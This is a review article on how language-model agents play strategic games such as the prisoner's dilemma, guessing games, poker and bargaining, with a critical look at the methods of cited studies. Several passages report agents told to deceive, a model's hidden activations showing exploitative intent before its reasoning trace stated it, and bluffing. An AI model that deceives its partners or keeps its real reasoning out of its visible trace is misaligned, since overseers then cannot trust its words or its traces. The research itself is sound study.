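# Language-Model Agents in Games of Choice and Games of Communication

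## Games of choice, games of communication, and how a language model plays them

A language-model agent is a large language model, together with its prompt and any memory or tools, acting as a player. Since about 2022, researchers have put such agents into strategic games, where one player's best move depends on what the others do. Some of these games come from economics, such as the prisoner's dilemma, auctions and bargaining. Others are card games, board games, or party games like Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile side and the rest try to identify them. Researchers use these games to see how well a model anticipates other players, and whether it cooperates or deceives when doing so would benefit it. Games suit this purpose because their rules limit what players can do and assign a number to the result, so an experimenter can change one feature and run the game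 again.

The games differ most visibly in how much the players talk. In some they only choose moves, and in others nearly everything happens in conversation. Without some basic game theory, it is hard to judge whether these are two kinds of game or two ends of a scale.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

*Game Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, formally defines a game as a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of strategies. A fuller description also includes each player's information, meaning what they know when they choose.

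The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor separately tempts two prisoners to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Experiments with language models usually leave out the story and call the actions Cooperate (silence) and Defect (confession). Many use the payoffs below, with the row player's number first.

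| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, which means it does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does. Row can work this out from its own payoffs, without predicting Column's choice. Column faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow their own interest both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

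Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise theirs from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0.

Most games have no dominant strategy, and some have no equilibrium in fixed moves. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A player who chooses predictably loses to an opponent who anticipates the choice. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move, and here each player shows heads half the time. Against an opponent who does this, heads and tails both earn zero on average, so neither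 player can do better by favoring heads or tails.

### Repetition and the last round

The matrix above describes a one-shot game, in which the players choose once and never meet again. In a repeated game, they play the same matrix round after round and see the earlier results, so a player can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. In theory, whether this is enough to sustain cooperation depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

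If both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, the tenth is a one-shot game and both defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes as solving the last moves first, then treating those solutions as given while working back. It relies on strong assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player must keep expecting their partner to defect rationally, even after that partner has cooperated many times in a row. In practice, people play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

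When players do not know which round will be the last, they cannot reason backward from it. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*, and both players follow a rule called GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Steady cooperation earns an expected 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, or 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. At a continuation chance of 70 percent, cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns about 7.3, so two GRIM players are in equilibrium even though defection dominates in each round taken alone. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium players will reach.

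An experimenter's wording therefore decides which game the agents face. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses prompts that give the total number of rounds, usually ten, and backward induction applies. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, put a 70 percent chance of continuing into theirs, and it does not. (Their games in fact all ran for thirty rounds. At the stated odds about one game in 31,000 would last that long.)

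### Hidden information and cheap talk

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can know the whole payoff matrix. In many other games, one player knows something that bears on the payoffs and the others do not, such as the cards in a poker hand or the true quality of a product for sale. Economists call this private fact the player's "type". Not knowing another player's type is different from not knowing what that player is about to do, which is part of every game with simultaneous moves. Research papers do not always make this distinction. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe their prisoner's dilemma as a game of incomplete information, but their prompt gives every payoff, and the agent lacks only the opponent's strategy.

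Players may also be able to send messages. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, so the speaker need not honor it or tell the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, teaches a formal version in which no player's payoff depends directly on the message. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that talk can still matter because people respond to it and their responses affect payoffs. It can inform when the parties' interests overlap enough.

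A promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not change the payoffs, so defection is still the dominant strategy for the player who made it. But if the listener believes the promise and cooperates, the speaker gets 5 by defecting, instead of the 1 each player gets when both defect.

### One round, from prompt to payoff

A language model receives a game as text. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had two models play games of ten rounds. In each round, they sent each model a prompt containing the rules, the history so far and a question, then added both models' choices and scores to the history.

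Tirapongprasert and colleagues print a complete prompt. It first describes a repeated game with two actions, Cooperate and Defect, without naming the prisoner's dilemma. Four lines give the payoffs in words, one for each cell of the matrix, and another gives the 70 percent chance of a further round. A record of up to ten recent rounds follows, listing both players' moves. The prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step about the opponent's likely move and which action best serves the agent's long-run interest, and to finish with the line "FINAL ACTION: Cooperate" or "FINAL ACTION: Defect".

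The model's reply begins with a reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out its move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied one trace from round 14 of a game against a fixed program that always cooperated. They cut the trace short after each sentence, asked the model multiple-choice questions about the opponent's type and its own next move, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The first ten sentences mostly repeated the prompt. The observation that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round appeared around the eleventh sentence. The trace then went over the record several times, while the probabilities fluctuated. Near the thirty-fourth sentence, the answer about the opponent's type settled on an unconditional cooperator, and the probability of defecting rose sharply within about five more sentences. Defection is the right reply to that opponent because it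 earns 5 a round instead of 3.

Over 250 games, the answer about the agent's own move settled at a median of 98 percent of the way through the trace. This is some evidence that writing the trace contributes to the choice, though it comes from a single model with 14 billion parameters. The trace is also not a full record. In one round, words such as "exploit" appeared in readings of the model's internal activations about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote anything similar.

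The fixed last line lets a program extract the move. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) instead asks for JSON, a structured text format, with one field for reasoning and another for the choice, which serves the same purpose. The prompt names the game and suggests strategies to look for in the opponent, including tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If a model mentions tit for tat after reading that prompt, the mention is very weak evidence of how it reasons unaided.

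Once both moves are in, the program looks up the payoffs and writes the next prompt, whose contents vary between studies. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, return each player's moves and points for recent rounds, plus running totals. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a memory line for every earlier round with both choices and the agent's payoff. Tirapongprasert and colleagues return only the moves, so the model has to work out the points from the rules. In set-ups like these, the agent's only memory of the game is what the prompt contains. With a window of ten rounds, an agent in round 14 cannot see the first three. If it defected against a GRIM player in round 2, the prompt shows the opponent's retaliation but not the defection that triggered it, so the opponent looks exactly like one that always defects.

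### Where the survey by Feng and colleagues draws the line

*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research by how much the players communicate. The survey first appeared online in December 2024 and then in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

In a choice-focused game (the survey's term is "choice-focusing"), players decide mainly from observable actions and the state of the environment, with little or no communication. The survey's three main groups of such games are poker, auctions, and the classic games of economics. The classic games include the prisoner's dilemma, rock-paper-scissors, and the public goods game, in which each member of a group gains by leaving the others to pay for something they all share. The survey also counts chess and the video game StarCraft II as choice-focused.

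In a communication-focused game, players communicate as a core part of play and use language itself as a strategy. The survey's examples are negotiation, Diplomacy, Werewolf, and relatives of Werewolf such as Avalon and murder-mystery games. In Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, players make and break alliances in conversation and then reveal their moves simultaneously.

The division is easy to apply to extreme cases, such as a silent prisoner's dilemma or Werewolf, but the survey's own examples overlap. The ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, appears both among the classic choice-focused games and under negotiation, as part of a platform called NegotiationArena. The same rules are classified differently depending on how an experimenter built the game. Feng and colleagues also concede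 that poker and auctions may involve a kind of "action language" that researchers have yet to explore. The soundness of the division matters because the survey goes on to compare agents' scores across the two groups.

### A bet, a sentence and an offer

Poker is a clear case of communication without words. A large bet suggests a strong hand to opponents, so a player with a weak hand can bluff by making one. A bet is not cheap talk, because it puts chips at risk. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk carries no information in equilibrium when one player's gain is the other's loss, as in two-player poker. Bets can still carry information in such a game.

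In a simplified poker hand, the pot holds 10 chips, and the bettor, who has either a certain winner or a certain loser, bets 10 more. The opponent can fold, or call by matching the bet. A call wins 20 chips against a bluff and loses 10 against a winner, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should call if the bettor bluffs more often than that and fold if the bettor bluffs less often. Even at the break-even rate, the opponent can infer from the bet that the odds are two to one in favour of a winning hand. Because bets convey information in this way, poker belongs among the games with "little to no communication" only if communication is limited to sentences.

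The prisoner's dilemma with messages raises the opposite difficulty, because it adds a channel for words to a textbook game of choice. In a separate experiment, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran the game with and without one non-binding sentence per round, using the matrix above. Whether one sentence makes communication a core part of play seems to depend on who is playing. They measured how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move, on a scale where 1 bit would settle a two-way choice that was otherwise a coin toss. Messages carried 0.49 bits when the agents had no aim beyond their own payoff and 0.02 bits when they had instructions to deceive.

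The timing of messages also matters. In this experiment, an agent chooses its action and then writes a sentence that the opponent reads at the start of the next round, even though the agents' instructions describe messages as coming before the choice. A remark about the current move therefore arrives after the round is over, and works more as an explanation or an apology than as a promise. *Skill Issue* (2026) describes a version with the same payoffs that is much closer to negotiation, because the players exchange free-form messages before each of ten decisions and can make promises.

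The survey classes bargaining as a game of communication, but it can be played without language. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of economic games in which the experimenter can switch free language on or off. In its bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which loses value to each of them with every round of delay. In a two-round game, for example, a pot of 100 might keep 90 percent of its value after the first round. If the game reaches the second round, Bob proposes and can claim the whole pot, which is by then worth 90 to him. Alice, who proposes first, must therefore offer him 90 immediately and keep 10. The players can work this out by backward induction, without exchanging messages.

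An offer differs from cheap talk because the other side can accept it and make it the outcome, but it can still convey information. When neither player knows how much the other loses from delay, a high demand or a refusal is evidence of patience, or an attempt to fake it. A player can also manage with numbers alone. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a rule-based agent for GLEE's games that opens with high demands and lowers them on a fixed plan. The wording that accompanies an offer can matter too. Shapira and colleagues give the example of two proposals for the same 40–60 split, one praising the partner's expertise and the other appealing to money already invested, which a listener might well treat differently. In more than 80,000 games among 13 models, they found that the form of communication affected how efficient and how fair the results were, as did the number of rounds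 and what the players knew about each other.

### Messages, private information and conflict of interest

These cases show that the distinction between games of choice and games of communication is a matter of degree. A game can allow no messages, one sentence late in play, or hours of open conversation, and even without words, players may be able to inform or mislead one another through their moves. The two labels are still useful shorthand for the ends of that scale, but they conflate three separate questions: whether players can send messages, whether they hold private information, and how far their interests conflict.

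| Game | Messages | Private information | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, silent | None | None about payoffs | Partial: both prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with one sentence per round | Brief | None about payoffs, though agents may have secret instructions | Partial |
| Two-player poker | Only through bets | Cards | Complete |
| Bargaining by numbers | Only through offers | In some versions, the cost of delay | Partial: both lose by delay |
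| Diplomacy | Extensive | Plans and private deals; the board is open | Partial and shifting |
| Werewolf | Extensive | Roles | Complete between the sides, little within them |

The column on conflict is the easiest to overlook, because the conflict between players can change while the payoff matrix stays the same. *Skill Issue* uses the payoffs of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but the player with the higher total after ten rounds wins. If players care only about winning, only the gap between their scores matters. Mutual cooperation does not change the gap, a lone defection shifts it by 5, and any lead one player gains is the other's loss. The players then no longer have the common interest that gave a promise some chance of being sincere.

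A silent prisoner's dilemma and a game of Werewolf differ in all three columns. If a model behaves honestly in one and deceives in the other, the cause could be the talk, the secret roles, or the fact that one side must lose. Experiments such as those by Tirapongprasert and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues come much closer to isolating the effect of talk, because they keep the payoffs fixed and either allow or block communication.

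## Strategic reasoning when players see only moves

When players cannot talk, researchers have to judge an agent's reasoning mainly from its moves, but an agent can arrive at a good move in several ways. It may have calculated the best action from the rules, correctly predicted what the other players would do, or recalled the answer from its training data. All three lead to defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so researchers cannot tell from the move which one the agent used. They can distinguish them better with a guessing game that economists have run on people since the 1990s, because the answer that calculation alone gives usually loses.

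### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a game economists often call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player with no idea what the others will do might expect an average of 50 and guess 33.3. If everyone else reasons the same way, the average will be 33.3 and a guess of 22.2 would win. Each further step of reasoning lowers the guess by another third, first to 14.8 and then closer and closer to 0.

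The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If one player then switches to a higher number, the target rises by only a fraction of that number, so the players still at 0 are closer and win. Repeatedly eliminating dominated guesses also leads to 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7 and no higher guess makes sense. If everyone knows that nobody will guess above 66.7, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and so on.

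But 0 wins only if the other players choose it too. Suppose an agent plays with nine people, of whom five guess 33 and four guess 22. If the agent guesses 0, the average is 25.3, the target is 16.9, and the people who guessed 22 win. If it guesses 17, the target is 18 and the agent wins. The best guess is about one step of reasoning beyond the others, and the agent can't work out from the rules how many steps they will take. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, nobody chose 0 and only 6 percent of players chose a number below 10.

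Economists describe such players by level. A level-0 player guesses at random, averaging 50, and a level-*k* player gives the best reply to level *k* − 1, which is 50 × (2/3)^*k*. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) also uses the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. Their expected average is 40, so the player guesses 26.7 instead of the 22.2 predicted by the level-*k* model.

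### What language models guess

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on 16 versions of the game, 50 times each, with opponents described as in earlier experiments on people. In Nagel's two-thirds game against undergraduates, four of the models averaged between 9.8 and 21.2. The fifth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 35.7, close to the human mean of 36.7. Against students who average 36.7, the target is about 24, so a lower guess is not always better, although Alekseenko and colleagues treat lower guesses as more sophisticated. GPT-4o's average of 21.2 is close to the target, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 9.8 is well below it.

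The guesses also changed with the opponents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guesses averaged 6.7 against people with high scores on a test of cognitive reflection and 41.9 against people with low scores. Sonnet seems more likely to have been impersonating such people than predicting their guesses. The prompt told it that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, and in one explanation it cited its own supposedly low score and went with its first instinct. As a prediction, a guess of 41.9 would also imply an average guess of about 63, which is higher than random guessing produces.

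The explanations also show recall. In one, Sonnet named the beauty contest, listed the levels from 50 down to 15, mentioned studies of how far people usually go, and chose 14. Knowing those studies is an advantage against people, but it doesn't show that the model could cope with a game nobody has written about.

The two-player version tests only calculation, because the lower number always wins. With guesses of 10 and 40, for example, the target is 16.7, which is closer to 10. A guess of 0 therefore cannot lose. Against a first-year student, four of the models still averaged between 21 and 26, and Llama averaged 44.7. They seem to have applied the familiar reasoning for large groups to a game where it does not hold. People make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of students chose 0, compared with 37 percent of people attending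 conferences on economics and decision-making.

Researchers have tried several ways to make recall less useful. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguises the wording of the two-player game. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies the fraction instead of always using two thirds. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) switches to the less famous money request game, in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other. Starting from 20, one step of reasoning gives 19 and the next gives 18. Alekseenko and colleagues note that language models were less sophisticated than people in this game, the reverse of the usual result in the guessing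 game. Familiarity is a plausible reason, though the games also differ in other ways.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models retrieve a fixed level for each type of game instead of computing one. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Guesses mostly fell as the models grew, but the largest guessed 44.4 at every setting of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. That number is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the second stage of the elimination argument. The constant answer does not establish retrieval, because a model that repeated the same calculation would also give one. A repeated public goods game provides better evidence. The largest model contributed more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, but it generally did not cut back in a round announced as the last. It therefore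 responded to the kind of game rather than to the round it was in. These models are small by current standards, and Teo accepts that more capable ones do defect in a known last round.

Teo's data also suggest that a single number is not a reliable measure of reasoning depth. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed 44.5 when its parameters were stored at eight bits each and about 0.9, very near equilibrium, at four bits, though the coarser storage surely did not deepen its reasoning.

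The best evidence on current models comes from *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which matched them against recorded human players in a guessing game and gave them the results of earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, each winning 17 percent of sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 10 percent and GPT-5.4 only 8 percent. Whether 17 percent is poor depends on the size of the groups, since ten equally good players would each win about 10 percent. The models' ranking is more informative because it indicates that predicting a group of people is a separate ability from knowing economics. GPT-5.4 answered 95.6 percent of questions from an economics olympiad correctly and GPT-4.1 only 78.4 percent, but GPT-4.1 won the guessing game twice as often.

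People can also misjudge models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) finds in a paid experiment that people choose lower numbers, often 0, against language models than against other people. Their two opponents, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had both guessed 50. In a group of three where two players guess 50, any lower number wins, so the people who chose 0 won even though they had misjudged their opponents.

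### Separating noise from depth

Players also make mistakes, and costly mistakes are usually rarer than cheap ones. Logit quantal response equilibrium, which builds on work by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995, makes this part of the definition of equilibrium. Each player chooses move *a* with probability

*P*(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*))

where *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* and the sum runs over every move *b* open to the player. Expected payoffs depend on the other players' probabilities, which follow the same formula, and in equilibrium all the probabilities are consistent with one another. The parameter λ (lambda) measures precision, or how strongly choices respond to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 players choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always making the best reply.

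In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection always earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperation. In equilibrium, each player cooperates about 23 percent of the time at λ = 1 and less than 1 percent of the time at λ = 5. The model treats all cooperation as error, even when a player cooperates on purpose. Values of λ also cannot be compared between games with different stakes, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

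*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) combined this idea with levels of reasoning. It tested 22 models, including six smaller ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on 13 games with small payoff matrices. These included competitive games, prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts (in which two players do best if both take a risk on each other), a game with sequential moves, and three games with hidden information. Each model played each game 30 times, with a prompt to maximize its own payoff.

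Jia and colleagues used a statistical model in which a player's level *k* comes from a Poisson distribution with mean τ, which measures depth of reasoning. The player expects opponents to be a mixture of lower levels and chooses by the logit formula with precision γ*k*, so higher-level players also make fewer mistakes. They then found the values of τ and γ that made the observed choices most likely. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ranked highest, but their depth varied greatly from game to game.

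| Estimated depth (τ) | Competitive game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

The reasoning traces suggest that the models reasoned about opponents differently. The o1 model usually looked for the move with the best worst case, which doesn't require predicting the opponent's move. o3-mini tended to predict the opponent's move and respond to it, while R1 assumed that the opponent would pursue its own payoff. Longer traces were not associated with better choices.

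τ probably doesn't measure depth of reasoning in most of these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 favors defection, so o3-mini's τ of 3.35 reflects near-constant defection rather than three layers of anticipation. In the basic stag hunt, the safe move earns an average of 6 against a random opponent and the risky one earns 4, so every level above 0 favors safety. A high τ there indicates caution, although Jia and colleagues interpret R1's score as strength in cooperation. Even in the two games with uncertain payoffs, one move is best under both possible matrices whatever the opponent does, so a player can ignore the uncertainty. The competitive games are a fairer test because different levels favor different moves.

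The fits also have problems. If γ is zero, players at every level choose at random, and every value of τ fits equally well. γ is zero for GLM-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5 in 12 of the 13 games, yet the study lists depths of up to about 1.5 for them. For o1 in the prisoner's dilemma, a τ of 0.14 would put 87 percent of its play at level 0, which is random, but the study also reports an almost perfect fit, which random play cannot produce. The precision and fit figures for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 appear to be swapped. These problems make the ranking shaky, but they do not mean that the models reason equally well. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* does find strategic competence converging across 25 models.

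Jia and colleagues also varied the payoffs, the prompt and the persona assigned to the model. In the competitive game, GPT-4o's estimated depth rose from 1.54 to 1.94 when the payoffs doubled and fell to 0.73 when they shrank. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the estimate for Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered GPT-4o's to 0.51, but the starting figure for Opus comes from a fit with zero precision. A female persona was associated with an increase of 0.27 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude 3 Opus. However, they tested 22 traits on 22 models, for a total of 484 comparisons. Thirty were marked significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 24, so this is weak evidence that a persona's identity changes how deeply a model reasons.

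### Auctions and poker

Auctions can test either calculation or prediction, depending on the payment rule. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values an item at 50 should bid exactly 50, because a lower bid risks missing the chance to buy it for less than 50, and a higher one risks paying more than 50. The bidder doesn't need to predict what rivals will bid. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so this bidder would gain nothing by winning at 50, and how far below 50 to bid depends on what the others will bid.

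The auction results that Feng and colleagues review are from 2023 and 2024 and describe earlier models. Models showed some rationality in second-price auctions and used past rounds to improve. GPT-4 planned poorly over a series of open auctions with rising bids, but human judges rated language models above people at long-term planning in a first-price auction for water, so even then the findings depended on the task.

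In poker, players have to hide information as well as infer it. In the simplified hand described earlier, where the bet equals the pot, calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. The bettor needs to bluff because it raises their average winnings. Suppose the pot and the bet are each 1, and half the bettor's hands are certain winners and half are certain losers. If the bettor never bluffs, a sensible opponent folds to every bet, and the bettor collects the pot of 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. If the bettor also bets half of the losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff, so calling and folding are equally good for the opponent. The bettor then averages 0.75.

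Good play therefore requires deception, which a player can carry out through bets alone. An opponent who folds to a bluff has been misled about that hand, even if they know exactly how often the bettor bluffs. But the right rate of bluffing follows from the sizes of the pot and the bet, and a simple program could compute it. An agent that bluffs at that rate may have calculated it or recalled it from a poker manual, so its bluffing is little evidence of whether it would choose to deceive when the rules didn't reward deception.

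Equilibrium play is also much safer in two-player poker than in the guessing game. One side's gain is the other's loss, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average over both seats, whoever the opponent is. Predicting the opponent adds to the winnings. For instance, against someone who folds too often, the bettor should bluff with every losing hand, although a watchful opponent may then start calling.

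Early language models had mixed results at poker. Feng and colleagues describe a 2023 study of nine-player Texas Hold'em in which ChatGPT played too cautiously and GPT-4 too aggressively, and both fell short of optimal play. In the same year, an agent called Suspicion-Agent beat some conventionally trained programs in Leduc Hold'em, a much smaller game. PokerBench, a later test with 11,000 separate poker decisions, scores each one directly, so the luck of the cards doesn't affect the result.

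*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a newer test, a poker tournament between models on a platform that Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, a host of data science competitions. The top eight models on the platform's poker leaderboard were to play two-player, no-limit Texas Hold'em from February 2 to 4, 2026. The announcement came out before the final and gives no poker scores. A tournament win would not show whether a model played close to equilibrium, exploited the other models' errors, or had good cards. To tell these apart, researchers would need records of the hands, including how often each model bluffed and whether that rate changed with the opponent.

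## Cooperation and reciprocity without messages

Whether defection in a prisoner's dilemma is good play depends on the player's goal. A model that defects in a one-shot game may have correctly calculated that defection scores more points. If it cooperates instead, it may have miscalculated, or it may have made the same calculation but given weight to something other than its own score. Researchers therefore need to separate a model's ability, or what it can work out, from its disposition, or what it tends to do when it has several options.

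*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* gives an example from a one-shot dilemma between friends. GPT-4 described the game accurately, noting that it would have no later chance to build or repair a reputation. A self-interested player would take that as a reason to defect, but GPT-4, pursuing a different aim, gave it as a reason to cooperate, because its single choice would show what the friendship was worth.

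Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told each model to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. In one-shot play, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning switched on. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games. Defection under that instruction shows that a model can find the selfish move and will make it on request. It is little evidence of what the model would do without being told what to aim for, as in most of the other studies below.

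A model can also predict another player's moves correctly and fail to use the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 played Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to match but prefer different options. They receive 10 and 7 if they match on one option, 7 and 10 if they match on the other, and nothing if they don't match. GPT-4's partner alternated between the options. When asked to predict its partner's moves, GPT-4 did so correctly from round 5 onward, yet it kept choosing its own preferred option and matched only half the time. It coordinated better when asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

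### When cooperation pays

Against GRIM, which never forgives a defection, steady cooperation pays at least as well as defecting if the chance of a further round is one half or more, given payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The same comparison works for any prisoner's dilemma. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, and let δ be the chance of a further round. With the total from cooperating on the left and the total from defecting on the right, cooperation is at least as good when

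R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Raising T from 5 to 7 lifts the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.67 (4/6), because only a longer expected future can offset a larger temptation. The threshold also depends on the opponent. Against a player who always cooperates, defection earns more at every value of δ, because that player never punishes it.

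This condition doesn't apply when both players know which round is last, since backward induction then favors defecting in every round. But against an opponent who plays tit for tat, constant defection is a poor choice even in a game of exactly ten rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 5 once and 1 nine times, or 14 in total. Cooperating in every round earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds before defecting in the tenth earns 32.

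People cooperate much more when the game is likely to continue. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models' cooperation hardly responded to δ, the probability of another round, or to the reward for cooperating. This suggests the models followed a habit instead of weighing the future, but that inference depends on which values of δ were tested. Tewolde and colleagues also found no response in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ set at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player maximizing its expected payoff against GRIM would cooperate whenever δ is above 0.5, and so at all three values. A better test would include values below 0.5, where that player would defect.

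Forgiveness is similarly hard to interpret. Akata and colleagues matched GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the rest, using payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. GPT-4 never cooperated after the first defection. Defecting was the most profitable reply, earning 10 a round instead of 8, though it also looks like a grudge. When the researchers described the program's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected in every round. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10 percent under nearly all the changes of wording they tried. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again, which makes sense if the partner is a cooperator who defected by mistake.

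### Twenty-five models in the same games

The largest comparison, Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covers 25 models, 38 games and 51,906 trials. The prompts describe the payoffs in words, label the moves with neutral letters and state the number of rounds. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. The other nine, which were more expensive, played only scripted opponents, once in each combination of game and script.

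The models had fairly similar scores for coordination (0.62 to 0.85) and strategic depth (0.54 to 0.90), but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. This gap of 70 percentage points is a more stable measure than the 48-fold difference Affonso reports, which is so large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero.

The finding on depth is less secure than the one on cooperation. One of the five games behind it is a version of the money request game in which both players receive what they ask for if their requests total 20 or less. Each player must ask for at least 11, so the total always exceeds 20, and the study's stated equilibrium of 15 each is wrong.

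The cooperation score averages ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 0, so two players who took turns defecting would each average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get from constant cooperation. A model that cooperates less in that game is therefore not necessarily worse at finding the best joint result.

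Cooperation also changed greatly between versions of a model. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. Neither trend held for every later model. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7 percent, compared with 56.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. A company that switches to a new version of a model can't assume it will treat its partners the same way.

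### The last round

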